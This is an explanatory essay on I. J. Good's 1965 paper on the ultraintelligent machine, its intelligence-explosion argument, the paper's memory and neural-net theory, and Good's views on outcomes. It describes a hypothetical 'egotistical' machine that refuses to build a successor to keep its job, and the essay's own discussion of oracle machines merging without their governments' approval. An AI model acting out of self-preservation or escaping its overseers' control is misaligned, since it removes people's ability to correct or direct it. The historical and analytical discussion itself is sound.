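# How I. J. Good's argument about an ultraintelligent machine reached Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute

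## Who was I. J. Good, and what did he argue in 1965?

The intelligence explosion is the idea that once machines can design better machines, machine intelligence will rise quickly and leave human intelligence far behind. Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician whom friends called Jack, set out the best-known version in a 1965 paper. He called a machine able to start the process an "ultraintelligent machine" and defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The argument fills one short paragraph of the fifty-page paper. Decades later that paragraph became a standard quotation in writing about artificial intelligence and its dangers, usually without the surrounding text.

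### Codebreaker and Bayesian

Good made his name in statistics. Virginia Tech, where he spent the last four decades of his life, described him in its *In Memoriam* notice (2009) as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. His parents, Jewish immigrants to London from the Russian Empire, named him Isidore Jacob Gudak. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, in 1941. He also won the county chess championship.

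Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, liked to recruit chess players such as Good. Much of what we know about his time there comes from an interview he gave to a fellow statistician in December 1993, published in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996). Good reported for work on 27 May 1941, the day the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck*, and joined Hut 8, the section under Alan Turing that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher.

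He had already read J. M. Keynes and Harold Jeffreys on probability, and in Hut 8 he found a Bayesian method in daily use. Turing's team scored each clue by what Good later called its weight of evidence, the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the clue is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Using logarithms let the codebreakers add scores instead of multiplying. They recorded the scores in units called decibans, to one decimal place. Good suggested rounding to the nearest half deciban, found that this lost little information, and reckoned that it halved the work. He told Banks that weight of evidence had been an obsession of his ever since.

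Outside work, Good and Turing played Go and discussed whether machines could be intelligent or play chess by themselves. In 1943 Good moved to a section under the mathematician Max Newman, which used machines to attack a German teleprinter cipher. Its work led to Colossus, which Good thought was arguably the first working large-scale electronic computer. In his CV on file at Virginia Tech (2004), he credits himself with more than half of the theory for using it.

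According to the same CV, Good lectured from 1945 to 1948 at Manchester, where Newman was starting another computer project. He then returned to secret work for the British government for eleven years, and after that spent three years at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. From 1962 to 1964 he was at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States. He spent the next three years at Trinity College, Oxford, and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory, and moved permanently to Virginia Tech in July 1967.

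Popular accounts get parts of Good's life wrong. One that is widely read among people interested in AI is *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. It gives Good's birth year as 1915, places him in "Hut 18" and makes him fifty-two when he arrived in Virginia. MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, agrees with what Good told Banks, that he was born on 9 December 1916 and worked in Hut 8. He was fifty when he moved to Virginia. Sources also disagree on a smaller point, when he went to Manchester. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* says Newman invited him there in 1947, but his CV and the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* both have him in post from 1945.

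### How the paper came about

A few weeks of consulting for IBM probably influenced the 1965 paper more than any of these posts did. In 1958–59 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn from examples. (Barrat dates this job to 1960, but the paper's reference list includes Good's own 1959 IBM report on perceptrons.) Good told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb "provoked" him to write the paper. Hebb held that the brain stores memories and meanings in groups of neurons that fire together. Good came to think that neural networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

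Barrat suggests that Good may also have had a more dramatic motive. Machines had helped him and his colleagues defeat a mortal threat in the 1940s, so perhaps a far better machine could rescue humanity from its problems in the 1960s. This is a plausible guess, though Barrat himself calls the line from Bletchley to the intelligence explosion winding. In his own explanation to Banks, Good mentions only the Perceptron and Hebb.

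*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of two talks. According to a footnote in the paper, Good gave the first in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California in Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the American engineers' society. He wrote for both audiences, people who studied brains and people who built circuits. He finished a draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, and the paper came out in 1965 in volume 6 of the series *Advances in Computers*. It lists his address as Oxford, but the first draft dates from his time at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

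The paper's reference list gives the title of the January talk as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence", and economy is a concern throughout the paper. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to cost an enormous amount of money, so he wanted to know what it would be worth. The famous paragraph about the intelligence explosion opens a section on the value of such machines, because he needed the explosion to justify the cost.

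### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the paragraph runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines".
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
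5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument relies heavily on his definition, which requires the machine to surpass humans in every intellectual activity. That includes engineering, so he does not need to explain how a machine might become good at engineering in particular. As he states it, the argument does not cover a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at design, or one that designs superbly but can do little else.

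Good's phrase "even better machines" is slightly ambiguous. His definition strictly implies only that the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could, but he evidently means that it could design machines better than itself. The natural argument for this step is that humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a designer that far surpasses them ought to be able to design a better one. A small gap remains, because the definition compares the machine with any one man, and the first ultraintelligent machine would presumably be the work of a great many people.

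Good's argument also depends on a premise that he neither states nor argues for. One round of redesign yields only one better machine, so an explosion requires the better designers to keep finding improvements large enough to keep the process going.

Whether machines designing better machines leads to an explosion depends partly on the size of each improvement. Suppose each machine is a tenth better at design than the machine that designed it. After fifty rounds, the latest machine is about 117 times as good as the original, and there is no ceiling. Now suppose instead that the first round adds half of the original machine's ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Every machine still surpasses its designer, but none ever reaches twice the ability of the original. Good's definition and his remark about design are compatible with both series. Only the first looks like an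 explosion, and even then the rounds have to follow one another quickly.

By "last invention", Good meant the last one people would need to make. They could go on inventing things after the explosion, but they would have no reason to, because machines would do it better. The proviso that the machine be docile applies only to this claim. Good's paragraph does not make the explosion depend on docility, only whether humans can leave the inventing to machines and still be in charge. People who quote the sentence tend to omit the proviso. MacTutor, for example, prints it with a full stop after "ever make".

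Good considered one way the chain might break. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself out of all recognition. This reply adds a second route to the explosion, in which a single machine keeps upgrading itself rather than each machine building a successor, as in the main argument. He also thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction made the point, though he had made it before, and he cites three of his earlier pieces, the oldest from 1951.

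### Bowden's objection and the doubled cost

Good turns to an objection right after the famous paragraph. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". A speaker at one of the meetings where Good presented his ideas had said something similar.

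Good conceded that a very expensive machine with only ordinary human intellectual abilities would be uneconomical, since hiring a person would be cheaper. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. The ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than two people because it would start an intelligence explosion. Good suggested valuing it at a million times an existing estimate of Keynes's worth to the world, though he warned that the value could be positive or negative.

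Good does not say where the doubling comes from. He seems to have guessed that getting a machine to the human level would be the hard part, and that going well beyond it would then be largely a matter of spending more on the same kind of machine. A later remark in the paper supports this reading. Good thought that a baby's primitive ability to get to know the world around it was more remarkable than anything later in the child's intellectual development. If that is right, he wrote, most of the struggle in building an ultraintelligent machine will lie in building one with the intelligence of an ape.

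On this view, most of the expense comes before a machine reaches human-level intelligence, so a builder who has come that far would be foolish to save money by stopping. Bowden's objection works only if the project ends with human-level machines. Good took the remark as a sign that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion. But his estimate of the remaining expense is a second one he did not argue for, separate from the one about continuing improvement. Somebody could accept that ultraintelligent machines would set off an explosion and still think that the step from human level to ultraintelligence would cost a thousand times as much, or need ideas that money can't buy.

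### A forecast for the twentieth century

In his conclusions, which he described as mainly his own opinions, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention that man need make. He did not repeat the proviso about docility there. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He thought that until it arrived, people and computers working closely together would probably produce the best intellectual work, and that by about 1980 the results would be impressive enough to attract large grants. He was optimistic about hardware generally. The IEEE Computer Society quotes his 1962 speculation that by 1978 a machine of a million fast units might be large enough to model the cerebral cortex.

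In the amended draft of May 1964, Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which had a little over thirty-five years left. The century ended without one. Good had treated probabilities as degrees of belief throughout his career, so the phrase commits him to a probability above one half, but he does not say how far above. A single miss at those odds is weak evidence of poor judgement. It is no evidence about his other claim, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow if someone built the machine. He was far surer of that claim than of the date, and a reader can reject the date while keeping the argument, as most of the people who later took it up have done.

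Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's book are among the works that mention Good in the online library that hosts organism.earth's *Irving John Good*.

- Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, whose essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" dates from 1993.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, whose work was the starting point for the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and since 2013 called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
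- Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, author of *Superintelligence* (2014).

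## What does the rest of the 1965 paper say, and why is it rarely read?

Most of Good's paper is about memory. It fills 58 pages of *Advances in Computers*, including six pages of references at the end, and the section with the famous paragraph takes up about four pages. According to the contents list, Good then spent three pages on communication, three on how a machine might represent meaning, eleven on recall and information retrieval, and twenty on groups of neurons in the brain. He applied his theory of neurons to meaning in four more pages, and a three-page mathematical appendix follows the conclusions.

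These topics are connected. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be very good with ordinary language, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly. It would therefore have to handle meanings, and Good looked to the brain, as the obvious example, for the most efficient way to store and retrieve them.

### What the machine was worth

Good took his unit of value from C. F. Carter, who had estimated in a 1963 article on economic growth that J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. If that is one keynes, Good's figures come out as follows:

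- One keynes is £10¹¹.
- A megakeynes, his suggested value for an ultraintelligent machine, is £10¹⁷.
- A millikeynes, the most he thought anyone was likely to put up, is £10⁸, or £100 million.

A gamble breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the prize equals the stake. Here the break-even chance is 10⁸ divided by 10¹⁷, or one in a billion. In the online edition, Good's own figure for the chance that would justify spending a millikeynes appears as "108", with an editor's note to check the superscript. A probability can't be 10⁸, so Good probably wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, and the minus sign was lost. That is ten times the break-even chance. Good doesn't explain the difference, but a factor of ten hardly matters when the prize is this speculative.

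Good's remark that "the sign is uncertain" matters much more. If a finished machine is worth plus one megakeynes with probability *q* and minus one megakeynes otherwise, its expected value is (2*q* − 1) megakeynes. If *q* is 0.55, this is a tenth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success rises to one in a hundred million. If *q* is 0.5, the expected value is zero and no stake is worth paying. If *q* is lower still, a better chance of success makes the project worse. Good did not do this calculation. His case for spending the money assumes that good outcomes outweigh bad ones by a reasonable margin.

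Good thought a hundred billion dollars might be enough for an artificial brain that simulated every neuron of a man, at ten dollars each. That is about 360 times a millikeynes at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound. He also suspected that even a millikeynes would be hard to raise without building the machine first. A few years earlier, in his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had used a round figure of $100 million for the cost of a machine good enough to design a better one.

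Computing has become far cheaper since then. Grace (2015) calculated that matching the computing power of a human brain, as estimated by the roboticist Hans Moravec, would cost about $3 an hour. The comparison with Good is loose, because he was pricing equipment to buy. But Grace also noted that if Moravec was right, and hardware mattered a lot more than software, the robot revolution would already have arrived. So the price of the neurons was probably never the only obstacle.

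### A neural net connected by radio

Good put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. He expected computers to reach pulse rates perhaps a million times the brain's. But the brain does far more things at once than any computer of the 1960s, so Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. He wasn't certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

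Good suggested using radio to provide enough connections. Many of the artificial neurons would contain a tiny transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine. Two nearby neurons would count as connected if one transmitted on or near a frequency that the other could receive. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection, and rewarding the machine would improve the tuning. Each receiver would need numerous filters to pick up many frequencies.

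In the 1965 paper, Good assumed a neural net for the sake of definiteness, with an ordinary electronic computer and a large, slower information store at its "beck and call". He had already imagined a partnership between a general-purpose computer and partly random networks in the 1959 lecture, with a division of labour roughly like that between the conscious and unconscious minds. Good (1962) was more tentative, saying that random-looking networks might be necessary if programming alone could not get computers to follow typed ordinary language.

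A human instructor would teach the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, as one teaches a child. Good wanted it to have something like sight and touch, and perhaps artificial limbs, so that the instructor could easily grasp its inputs and outputs. He also proposed a rule for changing the strengths of the connections between neurons. Each connection has a small set of possible strengths, with a small chance of moving up one step when it helps to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of moving down one when it goes unused for a while. He made the changes random because otherwise the strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful.

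These pages give a few scattered reasons for expecting such a machine to do better than a brain. It could keep a complete film of its experiences, with an accurate record of the time. The attached computer could help it with calculations that people only approximate. Its attention span might be somewhat longer than ours. Good says that the computer and the information store would add little to the total cost, which is the nearest he comes to supporting his guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary human intelligence. None of this shows that the machine would be a better engineer.

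### Communication as regeneration

Good's theory of meaning starts from telephone and telegraph engineering. A square electrical pulse gets distorted as it travels down a line. Amplifying the distorted pulse would amplify the distortion too, so the equipment reconstructs the original clean pulse instead. Engineers call this regeneration, and Good used the word for any process of this kind.

In Good's notation, an encoder turns the source signal *S* into *T*₀*S*, and noise on the way turns that into *T*₁*T*₀*S*. If the possible messages are different enough and there isn't too much noise, the received signals form clumps, one for each message. The receiver finds the right clump and replaces the garbled signal with the original message.

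Good says spoken words work the same way. No two people pronounce a word identically, but a listener stores the word and usually forgets the sound, which leaves less to remember. Regeneration happens again with sentences and finally with meanings, so we often remember a book's meaning for years but almost never its wording.

Every definite decision in regeneration discards information. If a listener can't tell whether someone said "bat" or "pat" and chooses immediately, the rest of the sentence may make no sense. Under what Good calls probabilistic regeneration, the listener instead passes on something like "60 per cent bat, 40 per cent pat" and uses the later words to decide. This takes more processing than choosing at once, but less than keeping the whole sound. Good thought a machine would need to work this way to understand ordinary speech, unless people spoke to it with "priggish accuracy".

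### Recall as a calculation

Good compares remembering something to finding a document in a library. The customer supplies index terms *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on up to *W*ₘ, and the system has to work out how probable it is that each document *D* is the one wanted. Someone trying to remember a name does the same with clues. Good's basic formula is:

log P(*D* | *W*₁·*W*₂·…·*W*ₘ) = log P(*D*) + *I*(*D* : *W*₁·*W*₂·…·*W*ₘ)

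The dots mean "and". *I*(*D* : *W*) is the information that *W* provides about *D*, which Good defines as the logarithm of the factor by which *W* multiplies the probability of *D*:

*I*(*D* : *W*) = log ( P(*D*·*W*) / (P(*D*) × P(*W*)) )

This is Bayes' theorem in logarithms, and a close relative of the scoring Good had learned in Hut 8. If the clues are independent of one another, both in general and given *D*, their contributions simply add up:

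log P(*D* | *W*₁·…·*W*ₘ) = log P(*D*) + *I*(*D* : *W*₁) + … + *I*(*D* : *W*ₘ)

For example, suppose someone is trying to remember the name of one of a thousand acquaintances, all equally likely. The base-10 logarithm of each name's probability starts at −3. The acquaintance played chess, as did 100 of the thousand, which multiplies the probability by 10 and adds 1 to the logarithm. The two met in Cambridge, which is true of 50 acquaintances, so the probability is multiplied by 20 and the logarithm rises by about 1.3. The total is −0.7, or a probability of one in five. Counting gives the same answer. If a tenth of the Cambridge acquaintances played chess, as in the whole group, five people fit both clues.

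But perhaps the Cambridge acquaintances are unusually keen on chess, and 20 of the 50 play. Now 20 people fit both clues and the right probability is one in twenty, while adding up the separate contributions still gives one in five. The clues overlap, so the sum counts some information twice. Good therefore adds correction terms, which he calls interactions:

log P(*D* | *W*₁·…·*W*ₘ) = log P(*D*) + Σ*I*(*D*, *W*ᵣ) − Σ*I*(*D*, *W*ᵣ, *W*ₛ) + Σ*I*(*D*, *W*ᵣ, *W*ₛ, *W*ₜ) − …

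The first sum covers single clues, the next covers pairs, and so on. In the chess example, the term for the pair is log 4, or about 0.6. Subtracting it brings the total to −1.3, the logarithm of one in twenty.

The formula is exact, but nobody could collect enough data to use it in full. Good reckoned that a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs, and there are trillions of triples. Many sensible combinations will never turn up in any sample. Yet somebody who has never come across "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that they are related in the same way as "bus" and "fare".

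Good hoped to imitate this by sorting words into clumps, a study he called "botryology". He would start with a table of how often each index term occurs in each document, take logarithms, and adjust the numbers until every row and column added up to zero. The computer would divide the terms into two groups, find the division of the documents that fit best, redivide the terms to fit the documents, and repeat until neither division improved. Repeating the process inside each group would give smaller clumps. He also suggested using the table's eigenvectors to give every term and document a list of numbers. The correlation between a term's list and a document's list would measure how relevant the term was to the document, though he expected the calculation to be extremely long.

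The appendix covers interactions more generally, and what to assume when there is no data about them. Good recommends the principle of maximum entropy, which in his words means "to assume as much statistical independence as one can". For one of the two main kinds of interaction he defines, this means that someone who knows how often every pair of events occurs together, but nothing about triples, should provisionally assume that there are no interactions among three or more. The appendix is titled "Informational and Causal Interactions", but Good gives the causal ones only a couple of sentences and leaves their definitions "to the reader's imagination".

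### Assemblies and subassemblies

Good next asks how a brain could do anything like this calculation. He was sure that it searched its memories in parallel, rather like someone asking a crowd whether there is a doctor present, because nerve signals are too slow for it to check memories one at a time.

Good started from Hebb's cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that fire together. The many neurons in an assembly keep one another firing for about half a second. An active assembly tends to suppress the rest of the cortex, so only one dominates at a time. Each assembly might stand for a word or a familiar phrase. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies, so losing it does little harm.

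Good estimated the size of an assembly by borrowing a method of indexing documents with punched cards. A clerk assigns each index term a random set of holes and punches the holes for all of a document's terms on one card. The number of distinguishable cards is greatest when about half the holes are punched. If each card has 20 terms, each term should use about a thirtieth of the holes. By analogy, an assembly might take up about a thirtieth of the cortex. Good chose 20 because "twenty questions" is a reasonably fair game, and he admitted that his estimate was little better than a guess.

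Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected group of neurons inside an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They don't dominate the cortex, but they help determine which assembly fires next and so carry the recent context forward. Good thought the association between two ideas might consist largely of the subassemblies that their assemblies share.

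Good's best example is reciting pi, which the mathematician A. C. Aitken could do to several hundred digits. If Aitken had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, a 5 alone could not trigger the next digit, because in the opening digits of pi 5 is followed by 9, then by 3, then by 8. The last six digits should be enough, if no run of six repeats in the part he knows. For example, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is followed by 5. Good proposed that the subassemblies of each digit die away at different rates, so the ones still active show which digits came up recently and how long ago. He suggested testing this by finding the slowest speed at which someone could recite without losing his place. At any slower speed, too many subassemblies would die away, so this limit could be used to estimate how long they last.

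This also gives the brain a way to handle the interactions in the recall formula. Two assemblies share some subassemblies, and three share fewer. If each assembly takes up a thirtieth of five billion neurons, six unrelated assemblies would share about seven neurons, and seven assemblies would probably share none. The brain could therefore take account of interactions up to about the sixth or seventh order. Good didn't think this limit was serious, since statisticians generally ignore high-order interactions.

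For the strength of an association he slightly preferred a causal measure to the informational one. If *F* is the firing of one assembly and *E* the firing of another, the measure is:

*K*(*E* : *F*) = log ( (1 − P(*E*)) / (1 − P(*E* | *F*)) )

Suppose the assembly for "fare" has a 20 per cent chance of firing next, and a 60 per cent chance if "bus" has just fired. Then *K* is log (0.8/0.4), or log 2, because "bus" has halved the chance that "fare" will not fire. If "bus" made no difference, *K* would be zero. The strengths of independent causes add up, which is convenient if neurons do the adding. Good illustrated this with a firing squad in which two marksmen shoot at the same victim after the sergeant gives the order.

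Hebb's student Peter Milner had pointed out that nothing in Hebb's original theory stopped an assembly from spreading until it filled the cortex, so there could be only one. Milner proposed that neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good added a central controller, based on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's idea that an older region deep in the brain regulates the cortex. The controller would stimulate the cortex when activity was low and damp it down when activity was high.

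Good used the resulting theory to explain many things, including dreams, flashes of inspiration, the slow brain waves of sleep and why memories of childhood come to resemble fiction. A theory this flexible is hard to test, and he had few measurements to constrain it. He conceded that Milner's own account of short-term memory, in which recently stimulated neurons remain easier to fire, might explain everything without subassemblies.

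### Why meaning saves storage

With all this in place, Good can say what it is for a statement to mean something to a person or machine. It is the difference that hearing the statement makes to what they are disposed to think next. For a statement *s* and an assembly *A*, he suggests:

log ( P(*A* next | told *s*) / P(*A* next | told not-*s*) )

The full meaning is the set of these values for every assembly, every recent train of thought and every frame of mind. Good considered defining meaning by comparing a hearer who is told *s* with one who is told nothing, but rejected this because a statement the hearer already believed would then mean very little. He called this comparison the statement's "effectiveness" instead.

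The economic argument for storing meanings is simpler. Suppose there are a hundred ways of saying anything, and a brain stores each wording separately. Linking two ideas would then take 10,000 links, one for each pair of wordings. If the brain stored meanings instead, it would need only one link. Good's figure of a hundred is "a pure guess", but any large number would give a large reduction in links. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would benefit from this as much as people do.

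Good expected a neural net to pick up semantics from experience, as a child does, so its designers would not necessarily have to solve the philosophical problem of meaning. He also considered inventing a canonical language in which every statement had one standard form, but he thought that might take an ultraintelligent machine.

### What resembles later neural networks

That expectation has held up well. Modern language models learn from examples, with no canonical language and no agreed theory of meaning. Several of Good's other general ideas also resemble later techniques. His machine stores information in the strengths of its connections, spreads each memory over many units and runs those units in parallel. In his theory, the traces of recent words help determine the next one, which is loosely how a language model predicts the next word from the text so far. His scheme for assigning lists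 of numbers to terms and documents is close to latent semantic analysis, a retrieval method that appeared around 1990, and is distantly related to the word vectors in today's models.

Good also thought that money and complication could substitute for clever design. He wrote that a well-designed machine of a billion components might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", but that a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many might be equally good. Later builders of neural networks have relied heavily on size, but they have also needed plenty of ingenuity.

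The details of his design fared worse. Today's networks mostly learn by backpropagation, which calculates how changing each connection would affect the error and then adjusts the connections to reduce it. In Good's design, the strengths of the connections move up or down at random, depending on whether they have been in use. Language models have no half-second assemblies competing for control, and no equivalent of Penfield's central region. They acquire most of their knowledge from enormous quantities of text, before anyone rewards or corrects them, so their training isn't much like a child's education. Their neurons are usually numbers in ordinary digital chips, which do the arithmetic for many of them in parallel. Good proposed that an ordinary computer would assist the net, but computers now mostly simulate the net itself.

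### Why readers stop at one paragraph

It is hard to measure how many people have read the paper, but later writers tend to quote the same paragraph. In the excerpt on Gizmodo, Barrat calls it a "simple and elegant proof" that is rarely left out of discussions of artificial intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers introduces it as the basic argument in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky begins a long analysis of the intelligence explosion with it. These writers may have read the whole paper, but a reader could follow any of their discussions without learning that Good had a theory of memory.

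Good's argument about an ultraintelligent machine doesn't depend on the paper's neuroscience, so nobody needs to read the neuroscience to check the argument. Parts of it are also out of date, and Good warned that much of it was speculative to begin with. But that alone doesn't explain why it is rarely read, because people do go back to outdated science when a famous argument depends on it, if only to check whether the argument survives.

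The mixture of subjects better explains why readers might give up. In the section on the machine's value, Good proposes chess with a randomised starting position, calculates that there would be 1,440 such positions, and wonders whether some whales are ultraintelligent. Later he moves from library indexing to brain anatomy to the logic of firing squads. Each topic would interest some readers, but a psychologist interested in Hebb would not have thought to look in *Advances in Computers*. Good's subassembly theory may have had some readers elsewhere, since a 1964 paper from the US National Security Agency, transcribed by Ptak (2011), lists a separate item by Good with a title beginning "The Subassembly Theory of Memory".

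The available copies haven't helped. The 1999 online edition is missing several equations from the section on recall, which readers have to reconstruct from the appendix. Virginia Tech's repository lists its version as three pages long. On the other hand, the abstract on organism.earth gives three of its six sentences to the subassembly theory and doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, so the theory isn't hidden from anyone who looks the paper up.

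The main reason is probably that the famous argument doesn't depend on the theory of subassemblies. The argument applies whether the machine contains subassemblies, radio transmitters or something nobody had thought of in 1965. Good had already made it without the theory, in a single paragraph at the end of the 1959 lecture. The theory doesn't depend on the argument either. Good hoped it would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine didn't use a neural net.

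The main gap in Good's argument is its unstated premise that large improvements keep coming, and the rest of the paper supports this premise no more than the famous paragraph does. The technical sections are about how to build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good says that ultraintelligent machines will design all its successors, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

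## Did Good expect a good outcome, and did he change his mind?

Good followed that question with a guess that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". In the theatre, a deus ex machina is a god who arrives by crane at the end of a play to rescue characters who can't rescue themselves. Whether a god made in man's image would be good for people depends on one's view of human nature. The paper's first sentence sounds more hopeful: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

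Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil, partly because of that sentence. Then he obtained a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction". Barrat calls this a U-turn, but Good had never treated a good outcome as assured, and as early as 1959 he had written that his "explosion" might exterminate the human race. He mainly changed his mind about how likely a good outcome was, and the evidence for that change is a single document.

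### Utopia or extermination

By his own account, Good had the idea by 1951. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his 1962 book chapter, predicts "explosive" progress in science, meaning far faster than ever before, and cites page 107 of the 1951 volume of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, Series A. The chapter gives only the reference, so it doesn't show whether he already saw a danger in 1951. The citation does date the idea to about seven years before his work for IBM. If the 1951 remark was about the same thing, he didn't get the intelligence explosion from the Perceptron, though the Perceptron may have provoked the 1965 paper, as he told Banks.

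Good stated the danger explicitly in the lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958 and published the following June. He said that once a good enough machine began designing a better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

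Good didn't explain how to give a machine an aim, but his definition of learning, from earlier in the lecture, suggests why he might have thought that giving it one would be enough. An organisation with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure for achieving that aim in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. It may also get better at modifying the procedure, which Good called learning of type II, and so on. The aim stays fixed at every level. If a self-improving machine worked like this, people would have to get its aim right only once, and its later learning would make it better at serving them.

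Good did not draw this conclusion himself, and another passage complicates it. He suggested that a machine could reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, much as a child enjoys understanding things. Such a machine would have at least one source of reward unrelated to serving anyone.

He was also concerned that the transition would be too fast. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came close to a "critical size", so people would have very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half,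 if it happened within a century at all. Counting from the lecture, that means between 1972 and 1988.

### One oracle under the United Nations

Good was more optimistic in his 1962 chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other pressing fields would then make giant strides every month.

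Good expected the machines to cause problems too. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient low-grade robots they designed would put people out of work. Machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could suggest political and economic remedies, and they would need to do so to make up for the problems they had caused.

Good answered the objection that machines can't have motives because they don't feel pleasure or pain. He pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, which shows that a machine can pursue a target without feeling anything. He also suggested that machines might be able to feel pleasure and pain after all.

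In a note at the end of the chapter, Good wrote that we would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected reinforcement, the method he wanted to use to train intelligent machines, to produce such judgements. He doesn't connect this with the need for proper motivation, but people who can't follow a machine's reasoning will have a hard time working out its motives.

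The chapter also contains an early version of the egotistical machine from the 1965 paper. The machine is reluctant to build a successor, and in both works Good's solution is to let it improve itself. In both, he treats selfishness only as an obstacle to progress. He doesn't ask what else a machine that cared about its own survival might do to the people around it.

Good did discuss one danger, that machines might come into conflict with one another. To prevent this, he wanted the United Nations to end up in charge of a single machine, which he called an oracle. He was relaxed about how this would happen. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves together. He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and called this outcome a possible route to world government.

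This is partly a joke, but the plan has a difficulty. In Good's story, two rival governments own the machines, and the machines decide to merge. If they obeyed Washington and Moscow, they would merge only if both governments wanted it. Machines that merged without their approval would already be out of control, and it isn't clear why they would then submit to the United Nations.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be well worth the cost. His cost estimate is garbled in the scanned copy of the chapter, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, transcribes it as 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

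Good admitted that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, machines would still be extremely useful for retrieving information, and they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though gifted people would find most of it uninspired. The main hope of an explosion would then lie in specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

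### What "survival" meant in 1965

The opening sentence of the 1965 paper is stronger than anything in the earlier pieces. Good doesn't argue for it there, and his next sentence is about the need to understand the human brain. Barrat takes him to mean that the nuclear arms race, pollution, war and other problems had become too complex for people, and that only better thinking could save humanity. This reading fits the 1962 chapter, in which machines give political advice and might even bring about a world government.

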